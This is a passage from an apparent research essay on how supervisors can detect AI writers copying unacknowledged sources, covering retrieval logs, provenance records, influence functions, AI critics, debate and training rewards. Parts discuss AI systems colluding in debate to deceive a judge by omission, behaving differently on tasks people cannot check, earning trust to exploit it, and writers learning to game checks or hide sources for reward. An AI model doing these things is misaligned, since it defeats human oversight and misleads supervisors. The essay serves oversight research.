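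Suppose a copier would use a certain public dataset 90 per cent of the time, and an independent researcher would use it 45 per cent of the time because few others are suitable. Finding that both groups used it only doubles the odds of copying. If both made the same strange mistake, which a copier would repeat 90 per cent of the time and an independent researcher would make 1 per cent of the time, the odds would rise ninetyfold. Mestre called the resemblance striking, but he said that everyone in the field does more or less the same things, which makes coincidences more likely. However, he told the newspaper that the enzymes are rare and their RNA genes are hard to tell from random sequences, and he doubted that the agents could have found them so quickly unaided.

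Mestre himself said that nobody could settle the matter without looking more closely at what the AI had done. The New York Times reported that Anthropic's scientists had not described the exact prompts they used.

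## Examining how the text was written

To settle a case like the enzyme dispute, a supervisor needs evidence of how the AI reached its result. Christiano suggested letting the supervisor see which documents the AI opens, which narrows the search for its sources. If the AI opened 40 pages while it analysed the novel and the little-known essay was one of them, the supervisor can read all 40 in a day. The supervisor also has more reason to suspect copying, even before comparing the two texts, if the AI is known to have opened the essay.

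### Logs of searches and opened pages

An agent searches the web and fetches pages through software that can store every query, every address and the text that came back. *Demystifying deep search* (2025) describes a system that saves each search result and visited page in full under its own ID. The agents work with short summaries that include the IDs, and a checking agent can use an ID to fetch the original. Paywalls and dead links hamper citation checks, but a supervisor with the saved text can read exactly what the agent received.

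A complete log proves that a page reached the writer, but not that the writer used it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) notes that an agent may overlook a stored record it has retrieved, even when the record is part of the text the model is working from.

Many logs may also be incomplete. In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed 13,929 answers that 11 commercial search assistants gave in March and April 2025. According to the logs, Google's Gemini models opened no pages for 34 per cent of their answers and OpenAI's GPT-4o models opened none for 24 per cent, although search was switched on. Either the models answered from memory or some pages they opened were not logged. The median answer from Perplexity's Sonar models had ten pages in its log and cited five.

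GPT-4o's logs looked the tidiest because they listed almost no pages that its answers didn't cite. Strauss and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trimmed them. About 7 per cent of the addresses that GPT-4o cited were missing from its logs, so the model had either opened pages that the logs omitted or cited addresses from memory. A log with the uncited pages removed can't reveal hidden sources, such as an essay that the model read but didn't cite.

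These assistants are a year and a half old, and current products may keep better logs. Strauss and colleagues recommend that companies release a standard record of every retrieval step, with a fixed ID for each page. A developer that trains its own writing model doesn't have to wait for such a standard, because it runs the software and can store everything.

### Records that link claims to evidence

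Even with a complete log, the supervisor still has to work out which page each statement is based on. Rasheed and colleagues argue that an agent should record those links while it writes. One of their examples is a report by The AI Scientist, the automated research system whose papers Gupta and Pruthi's experts examined. The system claimed to have made neural network training more efficient, but its experiment had used 23 per cent more computation and taken 18 per cent longer. The logs showed which code had run and what it had measured, but not why the system treated higher accuracy as efficiency. Independent evaluators spent hours reconstructing what had happened.

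The record that Rasheed and colleagues propose is a graph with entries for sources, reasoning steps and claims. A source entry holds the address, an excerpt and the time of retrieval. Each link between entries has a label, such as "supports" or "contradicts", and a supporting link also has a number from 0 to 1 for the strength of the support. A supervisor can start at any claim and follow the links back to the excerpts. Four measures describe how good such a record is:

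- *Provenance coverage* is the share of claims that have a complete path back to a source.
- *Provenance soundness* is the share of citations whose source really implies the claim.
- *Contradiction transparency* is the share of conflicts between sources that the agent reports.
- *Audit effort* is the average number of minutes an expert needs to verify a claim.

Rasheed and colleagues illustrate the measures with an invented example in which an agent uses four sources to make three claims about whether language models answer more accurately when they can look things up. Without recorded reasoning, the supervisor can trace one of the three claims (coverage 0.33), one of the four citations is sound (soundness 0.25), and two contradictions stay hidden. With the full record, coverage, soundness and transparency all reach 1.0. The scores are therefore not evidence of what a working agent would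 achieve.

They also address the likely objection that larger models will make such records unnecessary. They answer that a reader of a correct report still needs to know which source supports which claim. That seems right, but their answer on cost is weaker. They expect automatic checks of the graph to be cheaper than checking by hand afterwards, and cite savings in other graph-based systems, but they did not build and time a system of their own.

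A harder problem is that the writer may fill in the record itself. The reasoning steps are then more text by the writer, and a recorded step may not be the one that produced the sentence. The source entries also cover only documents that the agent retrieved for the task. A writer that remembers the essay from training and looks up only the four letters it quotes can therefore get full coverage, even though the essay appears nowhere in the graph.

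### Tracing a faulty statement to its origin

Deep research agents often consist of several models with different jobs. In the systems that Hirsch and colleagues examined, *searchers* excerpt or summarize web pages, *researchers* write notes from that material, and an *orchestrator* assembles the final report. If a searcher invents a figure, the other models may repeat it unchanged, and the finished report won't show where the figure came from.

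To find the origin, Hirsch and colleagues compare each agent's output only with what that agent received. They start with a sentence in the final report that its citations don't support, and a language model then makes these checks:

1. It looks for passages in the agent's input that support the sentence. If they don't support it fully, the error is a *hallucination*.
2. It sets aside the passages that came without a citation. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the agent relied on *uncited input*.
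3. It looks at the citations on the sentence itself. If there are none, the error is an *uncited output*. If they don't cover the passages that support the sentence, the error is *insufficient citations*.
4. If the sentence passes all these tests, the procedure moves back to the agent that wrote the supporting passages and starts again. It stops when it finds an error or reaches an original web page.

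They ran this on reports from three open-source systems, using 20 research questions:

| | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation recall of the final report | 58.7% | 28.5% | 7.1% |
| Errors that began at the orchestrator | 84.7% | 52.6% | 100% |
| Errors that were hallucinations | about 31% | about 11% | 95% |

AI-Q and MS-Agent use a strong model as the orchestrator, and miscitations made up 70 per cent of the orchestrator's errors in AI-Q and 99 per cent in MS-Agent. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the number of an internal note instead of the web page behind it. TrajectoryKit uses a small model at every stage, and its orchestrator repeatedly attached invented statistics to real sources. Stronger systems therefore seem to fail more often by citing wrongly at the last step than by making things up. Hirsch and colleagues describe this as an observation because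 they did not test it by swapping the models within one system.

The procedure may also attribute too many errors to the last step. It checks that step first and stops at the first error it finds, so if a researcher agent invents a figure and the orchestrator then drops the citation, the procedure attributes the error to the orchestrator. When Hirsch and colleagues tested AI-Q's agents separately, they found faults in 71 per cent of the researcher's sentences and 31 per cent of the orchestrator's.

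Still, knowing where errors start can help to fix them. When the team gave AI-Q's orchestrator excerpts from the original pages instead of the researchers' notes, citation precision rose from 87.6 to 94.1 per cent. Recall also rose, from 64.5 to 69.7 per cent, but that gain is less certain because each figure has a standard error of about four points.

The hallucination label is the most interesting one for a supervisor who suspects copying. It means that nothing the agent received accounts for the sentence, so the agent either made up the content or remembered it, and the procedure can't determine which. Like citation recall, the procedure also skips sentences that don't seem to need a citation.

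### Changing the sources

A supervisor who can rerun the writer can test whether a page affected a statement. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) defines the effect of a document d on a claim c as

effect = P(c | d present) − P(c | d removed).

Suppose the AI makes the argument about the funeral dates in 18 of 20 runs when the essay is among its sources, and in 2 of 20 when the supervisor removes it. The effect is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which is strong evidence that the argument came from the essay.

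An effect near zero is harder to interpret, because the writer may have ignored the essay, found the same argument on another page, or known it from training. If the argument still appears after the supervisor removes every page, the writer can produce it from memory, but the test doesn't show what the writer is remembering.

The test also takes many runs for long texts. A report with 300 sources needs 6,020 runs if the supervisor does 20 without each source and 20 with all of them. The supervisor also has to keep the other documents fixed, because if the agent searches freely, removing one page can change everything it looks up afterwards.

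*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term *post-rationalization* for when a model answers from memory and attaches a citation afterwards.

The researchers added misleading text to a document instead of removing a source. They had Command R+, a model trained to answer from supplied documents, answer questions with citations. Then they took a few words from an answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added them to a document the model had not cited for that statement, and ran the model again. If the model had really relied on its original source, it should not cite the altered document.

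When the model made the same statement again, it cited the altered document in 12 per cent of cases if the document was random, 57 per cent if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55 per cent if the model had already cited it for something else. The 57 per cent figure applies to one type of document and one model, though later work sometimes quotes it as the share of all citations that are unfaithful.

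Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller open model. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer and cited the cartoon, although the article on Ledger was still there.

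When the planted words were in relevant but uncited passages, the citation followed them for 145 of 1,123 statements (13 per cent) on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions. On a fourth set, based on other web pages, the figure was only 2.9 per cent. Three search agents that other teams had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers did no better. The experiment would probably have detected an improvement of seven percentage points, but because the agents were given the passages, it can't rule out a benefit when they do their own searching.

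Khan and Bhuyan also added a control that the earlier study lacked, counting how often the model cited the same passage when nobody had planted anything in it. This control matters most for passages that an answer already cites for another statement. The researchers selected these passages because the model had cited them, so the citation rate before planting was 100 per cent. After planting, it was 79 to 90 per cent, counting any citation anywhere in the answer, so the high rate does not show that planting caused the citations.

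The remaining 13 per cent may not be post-rationalization either. A model told to answer from the passages may be following instructions when it cites one that contains the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan mention this possibility but did not check the cases by hand. The test does at least show that a few matching words can change which passage a model cites. Readers can therefore use a citation to find the words, but the model may have got its answer elsewhere.

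### Estimating the influence of training documents

Removing a page from the writer's sources is easy, but removing a document from its training means training the model again without it. For the 3.2 billion documents behind the OLMo models, that would take 3.2 billion training runs. *Influence functions* estimate the result without retraining. For a training document z and an output q, the basic formula is

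influence of z on q = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

L is the *loss*, which is low when the model assigns a text a high probability. The gradient ∇L lists how the loss changes when each of the model's parameters increases slightly. Training on z moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss on z. If the gradient of the loss on q points the same way, that step also makes q more probable, and multiplying the two gradients measures how closely they align. H, the *Hessian*, describes how sharply the average loss over all the training data curves in each direction. Dividing by it gives less weight to directions in which the rest of the data strongly constrains the parameters. A high score means that without z, the model would have been less likely to write q.

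Suppose a model has only two parameters, and the gradient is (2, 1) for the AI's analysis of the novel, (3, 0) for the essay and (0, 4) for an unrelated review. If H has the values 1 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the essay's influence is 2·3/1 + 1·0/4 = 6, and the review's is 2·0/1 + 1·4/4 = 1.

For a model with 7 billion parameters, H would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers use approximations. Even these require a lot of computing. In tests reported in *STRIDE* (2026), two existing methods were too slow to finish on a model with 1.38 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Checking the results requires further computing. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) puts the retraining needed to validate its attributions at about 5,700 hours on a graphics processor. Like OLMoTrace, these methods also need the complete training data.

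The formula depends on assumptions that usually don't hold for language models, such as that training has reached a minimum of the loss. It also scores each document separately. If the training data contains fifty copies of the essay, removing one changes almost nothing, so each copy may score low even though the model learned the argument from them collectively.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether the highest-scoring sentences are the ones a person would expect. They trained one small model on Wikipedia and another on the same text without the sentences that supported certain facts. For each fact that only the first model learned, they examined the ten most influential training sentences. Only 19 per cent of these sentences named both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France, while 66 per cent named just one. Some were fragments, such as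 "Buenos Aires, October 23."

These were GPT-2-type models, far smaller than current products. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) notes that the gap between influential passages and passages that state the fact narrows as models grow. But the gap remained in the larger models that earlier researchers tested. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, one team examined models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and found documents supporting a fact among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases.

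Even an exact influence score would not identify copying. Thousands of texts about unreliable narrators may have helped the model write its analysis without supplying the argument. The model may also have learned the argument from a blog post that summarized the essay, in which case the blog post would score high and the essay low, although the idea came from the essay. A supervisor could use influence scores to list possible sources, but would still have to compare the ideas part by part.

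### Training a model to name its sources

Developers could instead train the model to remember where it learned things. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) did this by putting an identifier into each training document and then training the model to cite the identifiers in its answers. The method worked when the researchers also trained the model on varied versions of the documents.

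Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, extended the idea to Wikipedia articles, web pages and scientific papers, using the documents' titles as identifiers. When each document ended with its title, a model learned to name the source of a passage it could repeat verbatim, but rarely of a fact it had reworded. So they generated additional training questions. Some gave the model a title and asked about the document's content, and others gave it facts and asked for the title. This raised citation precision on every task, by up to 30.2 percentage points.

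The software lets the model cite only titles in the collection, so it can't invent a source, but it can still choose the wrong one. Most of the scoring measures whether the cited document supports the answer, and a model that has learned to match facts with titles could pick a supporting title after composing the answer, much as Command R+ may have done with its documents. The strongest evidence of faithfulness would come from the fictional documents in the test, since the model is unlikely to have learned their contents anywhere else. The tasks cover facts and explanations, but a critic's argument may be harder to tie to a title.

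### Stated reasoning and internal states

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the reasoning names a source, the supervisor can open it and compare it with the text. The supervisor can also easily check the log to see whether the model opened a page it claims to have consulted. But if the reasoning doesn't mention a source, that is only weak evidence that the model didn't draw on it, because the model may have learned an argument in training without learning who made it. Rewarding the model for reporting its sources might encourage it to name the ones it knows about, but can't help it identify the ones it doesn't.

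Some evidence suggests caution in relying on a model's stated reasoning. Khan and Bhuyan cite a 2025 analysis, VERITAS, which found that the written reasoning of two of the agents tested did not always match their searches, the information they found or their answers. Wallat and colleagues point to earlier research in which models relied heavily on their written reasoning for some tasks and added it afterwards for others. Neither finding shows how often a model's reasoning names a source that the model learned in training. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor, so supervisors can't assume that stated reasoning will become more informative as models improve.

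Researchers can also look inside the model, most obviously at its *attention weights*, which show how strongly it draws on each passage as it produces a word. *The Deterministic Horizon* rejects these as a test, since a model that has already answered from memory will also attend to the passage it is about to cite. It proposes *activation patching*, in which researchers replace some of the model's internal values with those from a run without the document and see whether the claim changes. This is a more precise version of removing the source, and like that method it works only on documents that the model receives during the task. It can't isolate a text from training, because that text's traces are in parameters it shares with billions of other texts.

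A supervisor who has a complete log and can rerun the AI has a good chance of finding out whether it copied a page it opened, but can learn little about what it remembers from training. If the AI learned the essay in training and opened only the novel and the four letters, its log would contain the same sources as if it had worked out the argument itself.

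## Using AI critics and debate to find hidden sources

Even when no log lists the little-known essay, another AI system trained on the same texts as the writer may be able to identify it. This second system can act as a *critic*, which looks for faults in the writer's text and reports them to the supervisor. If the critic names the essay, the supervisor can compare the two texts.

The supervisor doesn't have to take the critic's word that a text's main argument is old, because the critic can prove it by producing one earlier document that contains the argument. Proving that the argument is new would require a complete search of earlier documents, so in practice a claim of originality rests on an incomplete search that found nothing. An old argument may still be a rediscovery, as the enzyme dispute showed, but the supervisor can at least compare the two texts and judge whether they share details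 that a second author would hardly have chosen by chance.

If a library holds a million documents and each comparison takes ten minutes, comparing the AI's analysis with all of them would take about 167,000 hours, or more than 80 years of full-time work. If a critic names the essay and the page on which its author compares the funeral dates, the supervisor needs only ten minutes. Even if the critic offers five candidates and only the last is right, checking them takes less than an hour. The supervisor should get the essay from a library or its publisher and check its date, because critics, like writers, can invent sources.

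In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a 2023 workshop talk, the alignment researcher Jan Leike said that evaluating something is generally easier than producing it. For example, confirming a bug in a program when somebody points to the line is much easier than finding it. He acknowledged exceptions in cryptography, where encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption. Tracing a reworked essay to an unknown source is similarly hard, but once a critic names the source, the supervisor can confirm it much more easily, as with the bug.

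### A critic that points out faults

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained critics at OpenAI as follows:

1. People wrote answers to a set of questions, and a model learned to produce similar answers.
2. People read the model's answers, marked whether each had a flaw, and described the flaw.
3. The model learned to write such critiques, and people marked which of them identified a real flaw.
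4. The researchers trained one model on all these tasks together and repeated the process with new answers.

Each task was to summarize one aspect of a short text. In one example, the task was to give the setting of a story about a quiet king. The answer was a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the kingdom is in a video game, Minecraft. People who received the model's critiques found about 50 per cent more flaws than people without them. People with critiques also found the intended flaw 50 per cent more often in summaries that humans had written to mislead.

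Such a critic would be good at catching a distorted source, because it can quote the sentence that the report gets wrong. It can also flag an invented citation, which the supervisor can confirm by looking it up. The reworked essay is harder, because every flaw in the experiment was a mismatch with a passage supplied with the task. A critic trained only on such flaws has never had to find a text it wasn't given. To catch the reworked essay, it would need a search tool, a good memory for sources, and training examples of copying.

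Saunders and colleagues also compared how well their models could tell that an answer was flawed with how well they could describe the flaw. They found no clear trend of this gap narrowing as models grew, which implies that even large models have relevant knowledge that they don't put into critiques. In a plagiarism check, a critic might correctly rate an essay as probably derivative but not name a source, leaving the supervisor with nothing to compare it to.

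In a talk, Leike explained how to measure whether a critic helps. Researchers plant a subtle flaw in a real answer and show evaluators either the original or the flawed version, chosen at random. Some evaluators work alone and others have a critic, and the researchers count how many in each group find the flaw. The same design would work for copying if the planted flaw were a section reworked from an obscure article. An audience member objected that a detector might notice the alteration itself, and Leike agreed that such clues could be hard to remove. To check for this in a plagiarism test, some essays could contain a replacement section that the same model wrote without a source, because a critic that merely notices a change of style would flag those too.

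### Debate before a judge

Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, gives the critic an opponent. One system argues that the analysis of the novel is copied, and the other argues that it is original. They take turns replying to each other for a fixed number of rounds. A judge, either a person or a weaker AI system, then reads the transcript and decides.

An opponent adds little when a citation is invented, since the judge only has to look up the reference. It adds more when the dispute is about whether a source was distorted. If the accuser quotes a sentence that seems to contradict the report, the defender can quote the next paragraph of the source, which qualifies that sentence. In the case of the reworked essay, the accuser has to produce the essay, and the defender can answer with an even older text that makes the same argument, which would show that the idea was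 already in circulation. If neither system knows the essay, the accuser can't produce it, and the judge will probably wrongly decide for the defender, even though neither side has lied.

In some early experiments, as in this situation, the judge could not read the text in dispute. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarizes them. In 2022, short debates about a passage failed to make judges more accurate. But in 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues found that when debaters could read a passage hidden from the judge, debate worked better than *consultancy*, in which a single system argues for one answer. Akbir Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between stronger models also helped weaker AI judges in this setting. When Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate without hidden information that year, however,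 it did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer directly.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests that when the judge couldn't see the passage, some of debate's advantage came from bringing evidence to the judge rather than from better checking. This is encouraging for plagiarism checks, because the supervisor lacks evidence. However, the debaters were given the relevant passage, whereas an accuser in a plagiarism check would first have to find the source essay.

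In Elasky and colleagues' own experiment, the judge could see all the material. A strong model solved programming problems and visual puzzles, a critic using the same model agreed or disagreed with each solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers averaged the judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so that it couldn't score well by approving everything. Compared with consultancy, debate raised the score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairs of models and made no difference in the other two. Most of the gain came from judges rejecting more wrong solutions.

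The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked its objections instead of just summarizing them. Elasky and colleagues treat this condition as a hypothesis because they had only five pairs. They found that a single critique without rebuttals worked about as well as the full debate, so a supervisor could start with one good critic. But rebuttals might matter more in a plagiarism case, where the defender can bring in a document that the judge hasn't seen.

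Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with a total of 507 human judges. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life, in three turns of at most 100 words per side. The judges chose between a true and a false statement, and the share who chose the true one rose from 41.3 per cent before reading a debate to 57.6 per cent afterwards. Consultancy, in which an AI argues for only one side, didn't help, with 51.3 per cent correct before and 48.8 per cent after.

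The improvement is statistically significant, but the final accuracy is still low for a choice between two options. The percentages are consistent with 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people, and in a group that size, 57.6 per cent is not clearly better than guessing. AI judges were much more accurate at the start. Their accuracy rose from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent for GPT-5.2 and fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4, though the fall was not statistically significant. The debaters had no documents that the judges lacked, so the experiment tested the effect of argument more than the ability to find evidence.

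None of these studies tests plagiarism. The closest evidence is Gupta and Pruthi's test with disguised research papers, in which finding the source was harder than recognizing the copy when the two were side by side. A critic's usefulness will therefore depend mostly on whether it can find the source.

### Dividing the work into small checks

A third procedure, *decomposition*, splits a task that nobody can judge as a whole into parts that a person or an AI system can check. For a research report, a program lists the statements, the citations and the main steps of the argument. It then gives each checker one small question, such as whether page 12 of a source supports one sentence, and combines the answers into a verdict on the report.

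Invented citations are the easiest to catch, because one checker can check each citation without knowing anything about the rest of the report. Distorted sources are nearly as easy to catch if the checker receives enough of the surrounding text. The reworked essay can pass all these checks, since each paragraph may look ordinary and the copying lies in how the argument fits together. The program would therefore also need questions about the whole essay, such as whether any earlier critic used the same discrepancy to reach the same conclusion, and someone would still have to search for that critic.

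Leike described recursive reward modelling, which extends such checks in steps. People first train an assistant on tasks they can judge alone, such as whether two passages make the same argument. The assistant then helps them supervise a task they couldn't otherwise judge, such as finding the source of an essay, and the resulting system helps with still harder tasks. This approach can check an essay for any fault that people could confirm once an assistant pointed it out. But a copied essay will still pass if no assistant finds its source.

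If a report needs 300 checks and each has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95 per cent. A rule that fails the report on any alarm would reject nearly every honest one, so the supervisor has to look into the alarms and decide which matter.

The answers may also depend on each other. Suppose five checkers each find a match between the analysis and the essay, and each match is twice as likely if the writer copied. If the matches were independent, they would multiply the odds of copying by 2⁵, or 32. But if both texts discuss the funeral scene, they will naturally quote the same page, name the same relatives and mention the same town. All five matches may follow from that one shared choice, in which case the odds only double.

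*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty in AI safety research. In its example, ten papers each give evidence that a new AI system is safe. If the papers are treated as independent, the risk looks small, but all ten might rely on the same mistaken assumption. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing decomposition methods have no satisfactory way to combine uncertain answers that are related like this. They suggest that it may help to map the dependencies between pieces of evidence, as engineers already do in safety cases. For a plagiarism charge, a simple version would group the matches by the choice that explains them and count each group once.

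### Knowing what the writer knows

Critics and small checks both give the supervisor information that only the writer had. Christiano wrote in 2019 that the supervisor must be able to infer all the information the writer has about how good its output is, but doesn't need to understand the writer completely. Christiano's example was linear regression, a standard way of fitting a line to data. It finds a good line much more easily than a person could by hand, but it probably has no information that its user lacks. Similarly, a supervisor needs to know that the argument came from the essay, but not how the writer chose each word of its analysis.

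A copy of the writer seems like the ideal critic for this purpose, because it has the same parameters and so contains any trace the essay left in the writer. Saunders and colleagues trained one model to both answer and critique, and expected the critic to have any information about mistakes that the answering model had.

However, a copy meets the requirement only in part. It starts without the writer's notes or the pages the writer opened, although the supervisor can supply these from a log. It also has to work backwards from a reworded argument to an author and a title, whereas the writer only had to get from the assignment to the argument. Huang and colleagues' models, for example, rarely managed this for reworded facts without extra training. And since critiques don't include all of the critic's knowledge, a copy might detect that something is wrong with the essay without being able to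 explain what.

Gupta and Pruthi's results hint that a copy of the model that wrote a text may still have an advantage. GPT-4o, which had written their disguised papers, recognized far more of them from the text alone than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. This might be because GPT-4o recognized its own way of disguising a text. It might also have been more willing to call any text plagiarized, which the test can't rule out because it included no original papers.

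A critic's good record doesn't show that it meets the requirement either. Suppose a critic finds the source in all of 200 planted tests. It may be good at finding sources in general, or only at finding the kind of source that supervisors know well enough to plant. Both explanations predict the same 200 successes, so the tests leave their relative odds unchanged:

P(good in general | record) / P(good only where tested | record) = P(good in general) / P(good only where tested).

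Christiano discussed the same puzzle in an online exchange about a process whose statements are true wherever people can check them. He thought it reasonable to trust the process if, from the start, it was more likely to be reliable in general than reliable only where people can check. His questioner worried that the second explanation could remain almost as likely, which would be dangerous if a system relied on such judgements many times. Christiano replied that the serious danger arises when the process pursues a goal of its own and earns trust in order to exploit it. Leike raised a similar worry about AI assistants, which might learn to tell which tasks people can check and behave differently on the rest. Supervisors can reduce the gap between the cases they can check and the rest by planting sources from many languages, periods and subjects, including texts chosen by outsiders.

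### Critics with the same gaps

Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI systems that share parameters, training data and training methods will tend to make the same mistakes. They are writing about automating safety research, but the argument also applies to an AI writer and its critics. For example, several of the papers on the Spanish plume describe it wrongly, so a writer and a critic trained on them may both accept the error.

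A simple model shows why adding more critics may not help. Let s be the probability that a gap shared by all the critics hides the source from them, and let m be the probability that a critic misses it for some reason of its own. The probability that k critics all miss the source is

P(all miss) = s + (1 − s) · mᵏ.

Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance (s = 0.3) that a source falls in a gap all the critics share, and that each critic independently misses 20 per cent of the sources outside that gap (m = 0.2). One critic then misses the source 44 per cent of the time. If three critics' errors were fully independent, all three would miss it only 8.5 per cent of the time (0.44³), but with the shared gap they all miss it about 31 per cent of the time. Adding more critics with the same gap cannot bring this below 30 per cent.

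The results on AI judges are consistent with this. Carro and colleagues tried panels of three to seven judges, and no way of combining AI judges significantly improved their accuracy, even in larger panels. Weighted voting by human judges raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. In panels of similar judges, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up more often than a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it. The opposite was true in diverse panels.

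Using critics from different developers, with different training data, should help with mistakes like the one about the plume. But shared training data can help a critic detect copying from memory. If the writer learned the argument from the essay, a critic trained on the same data has also been exposed to it, while a critic from another company may never have seen it. If the writer instead learned it from a blog post that didn't name the essay's author, a copy of the writer may be unable to name the author either. A supervisor would do best to use both kinds of critic and give them search tools that don't depend on any model's memory.

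Two debaters with the same origin might also collude. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) found that debate can remain effective even with very persuasive debaters, but it warns that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge instead of arguing honestly. In a plagiarism case, they could do this without lying. The accuser could raise weak objections and leave out the essay, and the judge would have no sign that anything was missing.

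### False accusations

A critic that has to find a fault will usually offer one. In the experiment by Saunders and colleagues, the critic had to write a critique even when an answer was perfect, so the researchers had the model estimate separately whether the answer contained a flaw and whether the critique was valid. A plagiarism critic likewise needs to be able to report that it found no source. Otherwise it will return the nearest text on the same subject, as a search program does when given an original paper.

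The judge also has to examine the charge. In the two pairs of models for which debate made no difference, Elasky and colleagues found that judges checked the solutions much less often once a critic joined, and treated the critic's disagreement as evidence in itself. A judge who did this with a plagiarism charge might accept it because the critic sounded confident, without reading either text.

Accurate quotations can mislead. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debate can produce a correct verdict from accurate statements and still convey other information that the rules don't control. A critic might quote ten real similarities between two essays and leave out forty differences. The judge could confirm every quotation and still overestimate how similar the essays are.

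A supervisor can guard against this by asking the critic for the date of the alleged source, the matching steps in order, and the matching details that the subject doesn't dictate. A second system should then look for differences between the texts and for older texts with the same argument. The decision still requires judgment, because the supervisor has to choose how much detail to compare. In the programming tasks, by contrast, a critic could offer an input on which the program fails, and anyone could run it.

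### Arguments too long to check

Some accusations would take the judge too long to verify. A critic might claim that a report was pieced together from 40 earlier texts. Comparing the report with each text for ten minutes would take almost seven hours. A longer argument could have ten main claims, each based on ten smaller claims, each based on ten quotations, for a total of 1,000 quotations.

In a debate, the defender picks the main claim it disputes, then one of the smaller claims under it, and finally a single quotation, which is all the judge has to read before deciding. This works well for a strict argument, in which the conclusion fails if any step fails. A charge of distorting a source often fits this pattern, since the dispute may come down to what one sentence means. A charge based on similarity between two essays doesn't, because if one of 1,000 matches is wrong, the other 999 may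 still prove the charge.

Even a strict argument can contain a weak step that neither the judge nor an honest opponent can find in reasonable time. Theorists have designed debate rules to reduce this risk, but Elasky and colleagues' experiment did not test them. Bowkis and colleagues also warn that AI systems may come to rely on reasoning that people can't follow, such as patterns learned from vast amounts of data. A critic might use such patterns to judge correctly that an essay is derivative, but unless it can also name a source, the supervisor should treat its judgment only as a reason to keep searching.

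The simplest remedy is to ask for a shorter case. Bowkis and colleagues note that, in their field, letting an AI choose a few key papers means trusting its judgement of what matters. This is less of a problem for a charge of copying. If the critic's three best matches are long, specific and in the same order in both texts, they may prove the charge whatever the rest of the essay contains. A defender can't clear the essay by presenting three original paragraphs, because the others could still be copied.

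## Turning the checks into training rewards

A developer can use any of these checks to set a writer's reward in training, and can add a critic's verdict to that reward. But a check that works well on finished texts may stop working once a writer is trained to pass it, because training changes which texts the writer produces.

Suppose that 1 in 100 of a writer's essays contains a trick that the check usually misses, such as citing famous papers that don't support the essay's claims. The check accepts 90 per cent of those essays and 50 per cent of the others. Suppose also that each round of training scales the share of each kind of essay in proportion to its acceptance rate. The ratio of essays with the trick to essays without it then grows by a factor of 1.8 per round (0.9/0.5), and after eight rounds more than half of the writer's essays contain the trick. The check's error rate for each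 kind of essay is unchanged, but most of the essays it is applied to are now the kind it usually gets wrong.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested automatic judges of maths answers and found that a judge's accuracy on finished answers did not predict whether the writer would learn to exploit the judge during training. The best predictor was how often the writer produced a given kind of bad answer before training, multiplied by how often the judge accepted it.

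### Paying the writer to disclose its sources

One of Christiano's suggestions was that the writer should hand in a report with its essay, to help the supervisor judge it. For plagiarism, the report could be a list of the works that the essay copies or refers to. Taylor and colleagues add that the report should be as informative as possible even when this costs the essay marks, as it does when the report reveals copying. Christiano's reward therefore pays for the report as well:

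reward = B + λ·Info.

B is the supervisor's score for the essay, Info measures how much the report tells the supervisor, and λ is the weight on disclosure. In an invented example, the writer can produce an original essay or rework somebody else's, and if it reworks one it can hide the source or list it:

| What the writer does | B | Info | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes an original essay | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 + 0.1λ |
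| Reworks an essay and hides the source | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Reworks an essay and lists the source | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 + λ |

The original essay gets little reward for disclosure because it has little to disclose. It beats the hidden copy only if 0.8 + 0.1λ > 0.9, which requires λ above 1. It beats the disclosed copy only if 0.8 + 0.1λ > 0.3 + λ, which requires λ below about 0.56. No λ satisfies both conditions, so the original essay never scores highest. The writer does best by copying in secret if λ is below 0.6, and by copying and admitting it if λ is above 0.6.

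A suitable λ can exist with other numbers. For example, if the hidden copy scored only 0.84, any λ between 0.4 and 0.56 would favour the original essay. But the supervisor has to choose one λ for many assignments without knowing how good a copy the writer could make for each. The better the copy, the less likely it is that a suitable λ exists.

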